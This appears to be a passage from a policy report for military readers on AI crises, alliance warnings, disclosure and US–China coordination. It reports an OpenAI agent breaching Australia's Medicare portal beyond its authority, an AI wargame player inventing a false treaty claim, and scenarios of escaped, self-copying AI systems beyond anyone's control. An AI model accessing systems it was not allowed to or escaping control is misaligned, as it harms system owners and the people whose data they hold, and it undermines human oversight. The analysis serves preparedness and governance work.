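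### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach in September. According to a November report in Information Age, an Australian technology publication, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By then the government was planning tougher controls on AI.

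OpenAI knew about the incident and could stop its agent, but it had no authority over an Australian government system. Only the government could take the portal offline, check which records were affected and warn patients, but for about three months it did not know that it needed to. When OpenAI published its self-critical report about Hugging Face on 26 August, Australian officials still had not heard about the Medicare incident.

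The government clearly failed to detect the breach, even though it owned the portal. It did not act before September because it did not know about the breach, so it would be unfair to blame the cabinet for deciding slowly. Fortunately, the effects were minor, but the government did nothing to limit them during those three months, and a more harmful breach would have had the same time to do damage.

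A delay like this can arise because a company does not notice what its agent has done, or because it notices but is slow to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help with the first problem. To address the second, companies need a duty to report within a fixed time, and a company in San Francisco needs to know whom to call in Canberra. So far, even the American task force can only press companies for prompt notice, because their accord is voluntary.

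The case also shows how easily an accident could lead to a wrong accusation. Suppose Australian security staff had found the intrusion first, without hearing from OpenAI. In 2022 hackers stole the records of about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, a private Australian health insurer, and the government later imposed sanctions on a Russian man over the theft. Investigators who found another intruder among health data would have had good reason to suspect Russian criminals first. As with the missile alarm, their conclusion would have depended heavily on what they already believed. Nothing in the actual case suggests that Australia blamed a foreign state, but a government with a less friendly relationship to the developer's country might not have waited for an explanation.

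### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In the year's last major case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods now used online. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models, and the case did not involve an AI system going where it should not. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and that there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

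Commanders rely on cryptography to keep orders secret and verify who sent them. A hostile state might use AI to find the same weaknesses, which is the most familiar kind of AI threat. It can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it knows how, so a war plan that must stay secret for ten years may already be at risk.

Detection went well. The companies look for such weaknesses before releasing a model so that defenders have time to act. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the government since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it,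 but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The government seems to have learned all this because the companies chose to share it. The NSA may have already known about the weaknesses, since it is the country's main code-breaking agency. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did.

### A week of warnings

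News of the discovery was confusing, partly because a different discovery was announced first. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One described new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of those standards, while the other three supported the security of such systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The published attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, on a kind of computer that nobody has built yet. These papers are unrelated to the weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

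| Date | Who | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Published the lattice papers, which pose no practical threat |
| 2 December | NSA | Operators of the most sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods |
| 2 December | NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office | AI companies' discoveries affect some cryptography in use, but are no "immediate and widespread threat" |
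| 2 December | Eight technology companies | Backed the faster move |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery is new and valid, but there is no immediate threat |
| 3 December | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | It remains confident in its post-quantum standards |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed that they had made the discoveries |

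The two American messages of 2 December were compatible. Nobody was about to empty bank accounts, but the owners of long-lived secrets needed to hurry. The NSA did little to explain this. In its own release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), it wrote of a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Readers could easily think this contradicted the joint assurance and conclude that somebody was hiding something.

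Specialists also had trouble interpreting the NSA's warning. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, mistakenly linked it to Anthropic's lattice papers, an understandable error since the papers had been published two days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more cautious. They noticed that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and that its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged, so the warning might be about something else.

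Scepticism could have misled people that week. Anyone who had watched two weeks of rumours end in an impractical attack had good reason to discount the next warning. Petrov's habit of asking whether the evidence made sense would have helped them on Monday, but it would have misled them on Wednesday unless they noticed that the second warning had a different source.

Britain gave the clearest official answer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the cyber centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was separate from the lattice research and concerned algorithms now in use. Whitehouse expected only states to be able to exploit it, and said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The centre kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for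 the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, was less helpful. Late on 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic". It told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum methods and called for a review of earlier projections. Soghoian thinks this assessment covered only the published lattice papers, which would mean that the agency had reassured people about the wrong discovery. The statement named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page.

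Outside experts had to guess at the details, and they disagreed. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method securing the web, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the missing details for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that the banking system was days or weeks from being exposed.

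*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in the confusion. On 5 December the companies and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, issued coordinated statements, and an official assured reporters that nobody needed to hoard food. Coordination improved noticeably within three days, which is a fairly good result for institutions handling such a case in public for the first time. The earlier secrecy also had a purpose, since naming the weak algorithms would have shown every hostile intelligence service where to look.

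It is hard for outsiders to judge how quickly the government decided without knowing the dates of the discoveries. If VandeHei is right that the talks began in the summer, months passed before the public warning. But security researchers normally keep a flaw quiet while defenders prepare, so the delay may have been a precaution. VandeHei also reports that the NSA went public sooner than even the companies expected.

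Moving to the post-quantum standards, as recommended, was close to a no-regret action because they protect against the new weaknesses whichever older algorithms are affected. But Soghoian warns that a rushed change can take down important systems, and compares it to the work to prevent the year 2000 bug, without the years of planning. The lattice papers also left Anthropic, in a phrase Otto quotes, "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of two of the new standards over the long run. NIST's confidence in them is therefore relevant, even if it did not answer the question most people were asking that week.

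### Who could tell the companies to stop

The NSA had clear authority only over the government's classified and military systems. In its guidance, it told their operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. Systems that cannot yet be upgraded may use larger versions of established methods as a stopgap. According to Otto, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order that President Trump signed in June sets deadlines for civilian agencies. Matishak and Martin put these at 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, while Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. The government could only urge banks and telephone companies to follow.

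It is less clear who had authority over the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's reportedly stopped in November. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied.

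The NSA was considering going further, according to Reuters, with proposals that would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would give the agency a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, so enforcement by another agency would also be a change.

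Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed and who could see the results. VandeHei describes a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' work. This is a reasonable argument for doing less of that work until the companies improve their security, but it does not settle how long a pause should last.

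Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI noted that other countries also have laboratories, and argued that finding weaknesses early helps defenders. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of that lead. But the 90 days refers to AI models in general, and a Chinese laboratory might need more or less time to find the same weaknesses.

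The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. A weakness that endangers American secrets may help the agency read those of other countries. The government has a procedure for weighing secrecy against public safety in such cases, but Soghoian does not think it weighs them fairly. He would prefer that NIST spoke for the government and that independent cryptographers could receive briefings and discuss them. More openness would help outsiders check the official account, though it might also help attackers.

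Secrecy makes institutions hard to judge from outside. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If this account is accurate, the surveyed practitioners who doubted that the government could evaluate AI systems independently may have been partly wrong, and a commander without access to the NSA's work could easily make the same mistake. But the account relies largely on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish secret oversight from none. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked companies to pause their research, saying it was not slowing AI.

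## How allies and rivals respond

The US government knew about the weaknesses in cryptography and could choose which allies to tell. It told Britain through classified channels. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with both countries, but its government did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. OpenAI knew about the breach, but no alliance obliges a US company to warn a foreign government.

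Each member of a coalition has to judge its allies' institutions as well as its own, and it usually has much less information about theirs.

### What allies fear from each other

In a 1984 article, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that allies have. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when it matters. The other is entrapment, in which an ally draws its partners into a conflict over interests they hardly share. Reducing the risk of one tends to increase the risk of the other. If a government promises firm support, its partner is less likely to desert it but may take more risks. Snyder expected the countries that depended most on the alliance to worry most about abandonment.

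Suppose American networks are failing and Washington suspects China. Poland relies on American troops to deter Russia. Its leaders might back retaliation they privately think is a mistake, because Washington might hold a refusal against them.

Both fears grow if the cause may be an American company's system. Allies could end up in a confrontation with China over an American accident. Washington might also protect a valuable company rather than make it switch off a system that is damaging allied hospitals. NATO's founders wrote the treaty with armed attacks by hostile states in mind, so it offers allies little beyond the right to consult when a friendly country's software harms them.

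Allies can also leave the spending on protection to others. The American economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in 1966 that an alliance which deters an enemy protects all its members, including those that paid very little. The largest member has the most to lose, so it usually pays more than its share. A small country may likewise decide not to test AI models itself if it expects London or Washington to find the dangerous ones. If the threat is an accident at an AI company, however, the largest ally might be the one that relies on others, because the country that hosts the company would bear most of the cost of shutting down its best model, while much of the benefit would go to foreigners.

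NATO's consensus rule would also let the company's host country veto any joint response, even a statement about the cause. The rule ordinarily lets a small country refuse a war it does not want. The other allies could still act alone or in smaller groups.

The host government would probably also know more than its allies, because it can question the company. The best-informed ally normally wants the others to share its view, but a government that suspects one of its own firms has reasons to delay telling them. An admission could bring lawsuits, demands for compensation and complaints from allied leaders.

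A larger coalition is more likely to succeed at a task that needs only one ally to succeed, and less likely to succeed at one that needs every ally to. This table uses invented numbers to show the effect when allies succeed or fail independently. If each of n allies has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that all succeed is pⁿ.

| Task | Who has to succeed | Chance for each ally | Chance with 5 allies | Chance with 32 allies |
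|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the threat | Any one ally | 10% | 41% | 97% |
| Agreeing to act within the hour | Every ally | 95% | 77% | 19% |
| Keeping a warning secret | Every ally | 98% | 90% | 52% |

On these figures, NATO, with its 32 members, would almost certainly notice the threat but would probably fail to agree on a response in time, even though each government would very likely be ready. The weak assumption is that members notice threats and make decisions independently. Allies talk to each other and follow each other's lead, so the real chance of agreement should be higher than 19%. But if all 32 depend on the same AI company for warnings, they will tend to miss the same threats, and the chance that any of them notices might not be much better than 10%.

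### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of its leaders expected that to change. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, passed that January, set up a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the committee's consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer.

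The consultants rejected the simplest scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the inspectors would have had to guess the intentions of people running legal plants. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March, proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Nobody else would have a legitimate reason to run a dangerous plant, so finding one outside the authority's control would be enough to show a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and time to respond.

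Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the UN in June after adding guaranteed punishment for violators and a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

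Baruch had asked the American military chiefs for their opinion. They accepted international control as a goal but wanted to keep the bombs until inspection had been shown to work. Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, warned him that a hurried agreement could leave no way to restrain a great power that broke it. This is a rare record of serving officers judging whether an institution, in this case one that did not exist yet, would be adequate to an existential threat. Their doubt was reasonable, and they expressed it as advice. But some of the confidence behind American policy was misplaced. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, which made waiting seem low-risk, but it needed only three more years.

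Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch five days later by proposing the same steps in reverse. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, all of them American, and then discuss controls. The Soviet government refused to give up its veto or let a foreign authority own mines and factories on its territory. It expected Western countries to dominate the authority, with some justification, since most UN members then voted with the United States. In July, during the talks, the American military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll to test their effect on ships. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent and never took effect.

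A better offer might also have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he would probably have refused any scheme that stopped him before he had one.

The effect of American atomic secrecy on an ally is less well known. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to keep working together after the war. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, reportedly told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and a small group of ministers authorised one in January 1947. Snyder's theory would predict something like this, because an ally that fears abandonment may start to rely on itself. An ally that hears about American AI accidents from the newspapers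 might respond similarly, by building its own models or keeping American ones out of its hospitals and power stations.

Governments could adapt some of the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme to AI. Advanced chips are scarce and concentrated in large data centres, so they are a partial equivalent of uranium mines. But while specialists in 1946 could identify dangerous plants, the same chips can run both harmless and dangerous models, so inspectors would again have to guess what people intended. Private companies also own most of the technology, and the United States has no monopoly to give up.

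### Why great powers fail to act together

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, used the atomic negotiations as a case in his 2023 doctoral thesis on why states fail to treat threats to humanity as emergencies. He argues that the outcome depends on the great powers. Scientists and diplomats may persuade their leaders that a technology endangers everybody, but those leaders also hear that it endangers their own country or could strengthen it. When the great powers are rivals, leaders usually put the national concern first. Truman's advisers believed that the bomb threatened civilisation, but also that the United States was safer with it.

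The agreement to protect the ozone layer counts against this explanation, at least in its most pessimistic form. The layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that would harm most life on land, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, while the Cold War was still going on, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed before the end of 1987. Soviet negotiators had won permission to finish some factories already in their five-year plan, a small concession in return for their participation. The layer is now slowly recovering.

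Rivals can evidently cooperate, but the ozone case was an easy one. Giving up spray cans would not weaken either superpower's military, and chemical companies were already working on substitutes. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which both superpowers signed, covered something of military value and went much worse. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme afterwards.

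An AI system that nobody controls serves no government, so it is closer to a shared problem like the ozone hole, while a powerful system under a government's control is closer to a nuclear weapon. Rivals should therefore find it easier to cooperate on stopping an escaped system than on slowing down research. But the same research can produce both kinds of system, so a government asked to help contain uncontrolled systems will wonder what advantage it is giving up in developing controlled ones.

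### Allied officers against an AI playing Russia

Most exercises with several allied countries have tested how well they coordinate, not how they would handle AI as a threat. RAND's "Cyber Surprise", one of the nine AGI crises that Girven describes, does treat AI as the threat. Two other recent games were about hostile states, not AI that nobody controls. An AI model played Russia in one, and human players used AI to write propaganda in the other. Both are still useful because soldiers or alliance officials took part.

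In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries simulated an Arctic crisis at George Mason University's National Security Institute, with a standard version of ChatGPT playing Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). A Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort, and the players had to decide whether it was a civilian facility, a commercial venture or a military encroachment. In each turn, the countries stated their own priorities and then had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response. If they could not agree, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act.

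When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some allied players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument. This is close to Snyder's dilemma, in which the ally with the most at stake takes a risk and the others must desert it or follow it.

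The AI also invented a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing a 1974 treaty on safety at sea. Latvia's attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. The allies still had to spend time debating how to answer a claim that was false but sounded plausible.

Wolfe did not set out to evaluate NATO's decisions, and the game made agreement easier than it really is. A majority could commit the alliance, whereas the real NATO needs every member to agree. The Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought the AI was too calm and logical to represent the Kremlin realistically. The attachés complained that they could not work out the AI's intentions. They treated this as a flaw in the game, but officers facing an uncontrolled AI system would have the same trouble.

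### A blackout in an invented country

NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, is the only institution the alliance runs with Ukraine. Its three-day exercise in 2026 was set in the fictional country of Perantsa. A hostile neighbour called Karti cut off the electricity with a cyberattack, and the players also faced a major flood and hackers who had taken over the banks. According to the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, Ukrainian officials played Karti and filled social media with AI-generated messages, including "Perantsa can't help, but Karti does", that blamed each disaster on the incompetence and corruption of Perantsa's government.

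Messages like that attack the perception that institutions are adequate. They may persuade people, including officials, that nobody will restore the power, even though they do not stop engineers from doing so. A general who becomes convinced during a crisis that the government is failing should therefore ask where that impression came from. If much of it came from social media, an enemy may have written some of the posts.

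A panel of judges scored the teams, and Karti lost only narrowly in two of the three scenarios. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the result as a successful defense of infrastructure by NATO teams. But the Financial Times describes a contest about communication, so the scores probably show which teams communicated better rather than which could protect infrastructure.

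FDD and the Financial Times also interpret the same remark differently. Yvonne Rötter, a German lieutenant colonel whose centre supports such exercises, said that ministries can "work beside each other but not with each other". FDD treats this as a verdict on the NATO teams. The Financial Times reports it as a comment about government departments, including Germany's defence and interior ministries, and as part of the reason Berlin pays for exercises like this one. The second reading is more interesting as evidence because it makes the remark a serving officer's view of their own government. FDD adds that some participants joined remotely from their own countries and had trouble coordinating across time zones, which is a realistic difficulty.

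Rötter thought the Ukrainians were faster, more creative and better with AI, but lost because their story kept changing. One of the Ukrainians replied that Russia's story changes every day too.

### What NATO has agreed

NATO allies adopted a revised AI strategy in July 2024. NATO summarises its aims as using AI responsibly, adopting it faster, protecting the alliance's own AI technology and guarding against adversaries' use of AI. One of its underlying principles, "governability", includes being able to switch off a military system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy therefore covers adversaries' use of AI and accidents with a military's own AI. It has no procedure for dealing with an escaped system that belongs to a private company, and it does not require an ally to warn the others about one. It does call for planning around alternative scenarios, which would be an obvious place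 to start addressing these gaps.

Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, has a more immediate worry that allies' AI models will contradict each other. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* describes his example, in which two allies train separate models on different satellite images and then send conflicting reports to the same NATO commander. Each of NATO's 32 members sets its own AI policy, and Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether they can agree on common standards for training, documenting and evaluating these models.

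Shared documentation would help the commander decide which report to believe, but a shared model might not, because allies who used it could all be wrong together, as three American headquarters were in 1979 when they saw the same false attack. Conflicting reports are a nuisance, but they show that at least one system is wrong.

Agreement beyond the alliance has become harder. At the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the documents from the previous two summits. The declaration is not binding, and because it concerns how armed forces use AI, it would have offered little guidance on an escaped system even if every country had endorsed it.

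### Whom to warn

A government that detects an AI threat has to decide how many other governments to tell. On the invented figures above, a warning has a 90% chance of staying secret if shared with five allies and a 52% chance if shared with 32. A small group can also meet within minutes and speak freely. But a system that copies itself between computers can survive in any country that did not receive the warning, and each extra recipient may have noticed something that the others missed.

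Whom a military tells should depend on the kind of threat. If the danger is a weakness that a hostile state could exploit, there is a good case for telling a few trusted governments first, as the United States did with cryptography. If a military's own AI has caused an accident, the most urgent calls are to whoever might mistake it for an attack, which may include rivals. Secrecy is less useful when the threat is an uncontrolled system, because no enemy government is waiting to learn what the defenders know. But a public description of how the system breaks into computers would still help criminals.

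Defenders can often tell people what to do without revealing how the government knows about a threat. They can circulate the signs of an infection and the steps to remove it, and keep the rest secret. The drawback is that people speculate, as they did after the cryptography warnings in December.

Sharing a warning widely does not guarantee that anybody will believe it either. In the autumn of 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and the United States shared far more intelligence with its allies than usual. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, briefed the North Atlantic Council in November. Britain took the warning seriously, but many French and German officials doubted it, partly because they remembered what Washington had said about Iraqi weapons in 2003. They could not fully check the evidence, so they judged the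 warning by how much they trusted the institution that sent it. France's head of military intelligence lost his job soon after the invasion.

An AI warning would face the same problem, and the problem would be worse if the sender's own company might be responsible. Allies could reduce it by letting each other's technical institutes examine a suspect model directly, before a crisis if possible.

### The case for calling a rival

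If an uncontrolled system can survive in either American or Chinese data centres, neither country can remove it alone. To use invented numbers again, suppose a shutdown does 10 units of harm to a country and removing the system prevents 50. A country that shuts down alone suffers the 10 and gains nothing. If p is the chance that the other country also shuts down, joining in is worthwhile when 50p is greater than 10, or p is above 20%. The threshold for a joint lockdown in the earlier example was much higher, at 91%, because the country had a decent alternative and a failed lockdown was a disaster. A race to build better AI is different because each side may want to continue whatever the other does.

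The calculation assumes that both governments believe the system is out of control. But the rival may be the attacker, and could plausibly blame a runaway AI to hide its role. It might also use the joint shutdown to study the other country's defences, or secretly keep its own data centres running.

These are reasons to limit cooperation between the two sides, but not to avoid the call. Each could describe what it is seeing and shut down its own machines without giving the other access to anything. Sharing this information carries little risk if the rival turns out to be hostile, since an attacker already knows what it has damaged. All the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise on rogue AI agents wanted a back channel to China for this purpose. European officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises found international negotiation too slow for the crisis they faced, which is an argument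 for settling the arrangements beforehand.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreement. The American version refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". The White House had said the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use the term. Since Trump uses it for AI in general, the two versions probably mean the same thing, but the different names could still cause confusion about which incidents to report.

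US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue on AI would cover methods for testing models as well as the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

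Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his government had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced American chips. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both leaders acknowledged a common danger while competing for the technology that causes it, which fits the pattern Sears describes.

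The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than what Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement could make an accident with a military's own AI less likely, but it doesn't address a system that is acting without anyone's decision.

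A channel also helps only if the other side answers during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Officers who plan to rely on the new line have reason to doubt that anyone will answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis begins.

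The Cold War offers two practical models for communication between rivals. The first is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side knew in advance what to report. An AI version might list an agent that has left its developer's control and cannot be stopped, or one that has entered the other country's military or power networks. The second model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Its operators sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature, to confirm that the line was working and that somebody was at the other end.

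## What doubt about institutions can justify

People who doubt that institutions can manage advanced AI disagree about what governments should do. Some want to adopt AI faster, and some want to halt its most dangerous development. Others expect states to sabotage their rivals' AI projects, and still others would prepare for several futures at once. Few of them present their reasoning as a formal argument, but a commander can examine each position's premises one at a time.

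### Moving faster

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, sent his commanders and senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Military AI is a race, and the force that adopts it fastest will have the advantage.
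2. The Pentagon's own rules on testing, certification, contracts and data slow adoption down.
3. Falling behind is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI.
4. The Pentagon should therefore clear the rules away and accept the extra risk.

Hegseth ordered his staff to get the latest AI models to the troops within 30 days of public release. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the aims its operators intend, but Hegseth did not define alignment and may partly have meant agreement among the Pentagon's own offices.

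Hegseth also doubts an institution, but he doubts that the Pentagon can move quickly, while most people who worry about AI doubt that anyone can contain it. He has good evidence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while the leading models change every few months. They think the Pentagon should have removed many of these barriers long ago.

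The comparison between the two risks is much weaker, because the Pentagon can barely measure one of them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half in 2025, and the office that handles most AI assurance has lost people this year. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. Its standard method for assessing models is not due until June 2027, so several generations of models could reach the troops before then.

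Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which wants to restrict AI development, but Kane and Chaudhry think better testing would speed up adoption, because they expect troops to avoid systems they do not trust. They also describe what can happen when crews trust a system too much. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, running mostly automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three aircrew, even though the Patriot did one job and had been tested for decades.

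Serving officers have said little in public against the strategy. The Associated Press reported in May 2026 that some military leaders were urging caution, in a story that SecurityWeek reprinted as *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. The clearest example is Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, who told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations. He could imagine AI choosing targets, but only if people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

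The other military figures in the story mostly described uses for AI. Lieutenant General Michael Conley had told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to produce, within seconds, versions of top secret intelligence that they could share more widely. Bradley did not ask the Pentagon to slow down, and his condition is compatible with Hegseth's strategy if somebody can test whether a system meets it. The story is therefore weak evidence of a split between officers and civilians.

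Adopting AI quickly is also different from racing to invent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, stresses this difference in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025). He wants the United States to win the economic and military competition with China "without triggering disaster" in the race to superintelligence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives three reasons to avoid that second race. The United States might lose it. The race might start a war, because neither side could count the other's AI the way it counts missiles, and each might think it was about to win or fall hopelessly behind. And the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. The paper adds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American attempt to get there first could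 prompt China to compete.

Speed therefore makes the most sense as a response to an adversary using AI. It helps much less with accidents involving a military's own systems, and being first does not protect against a system that nobody can control.

### Halting development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence with more than 1,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text, which is a single sentence. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The case that the organisers and signatories make for it comes to this:

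1. Superintelligence could escape human control, and the damage could be permanent or even fatal to humanity.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control it.
3. Companies and governments that are competing with each other will not stop in time by themselves.
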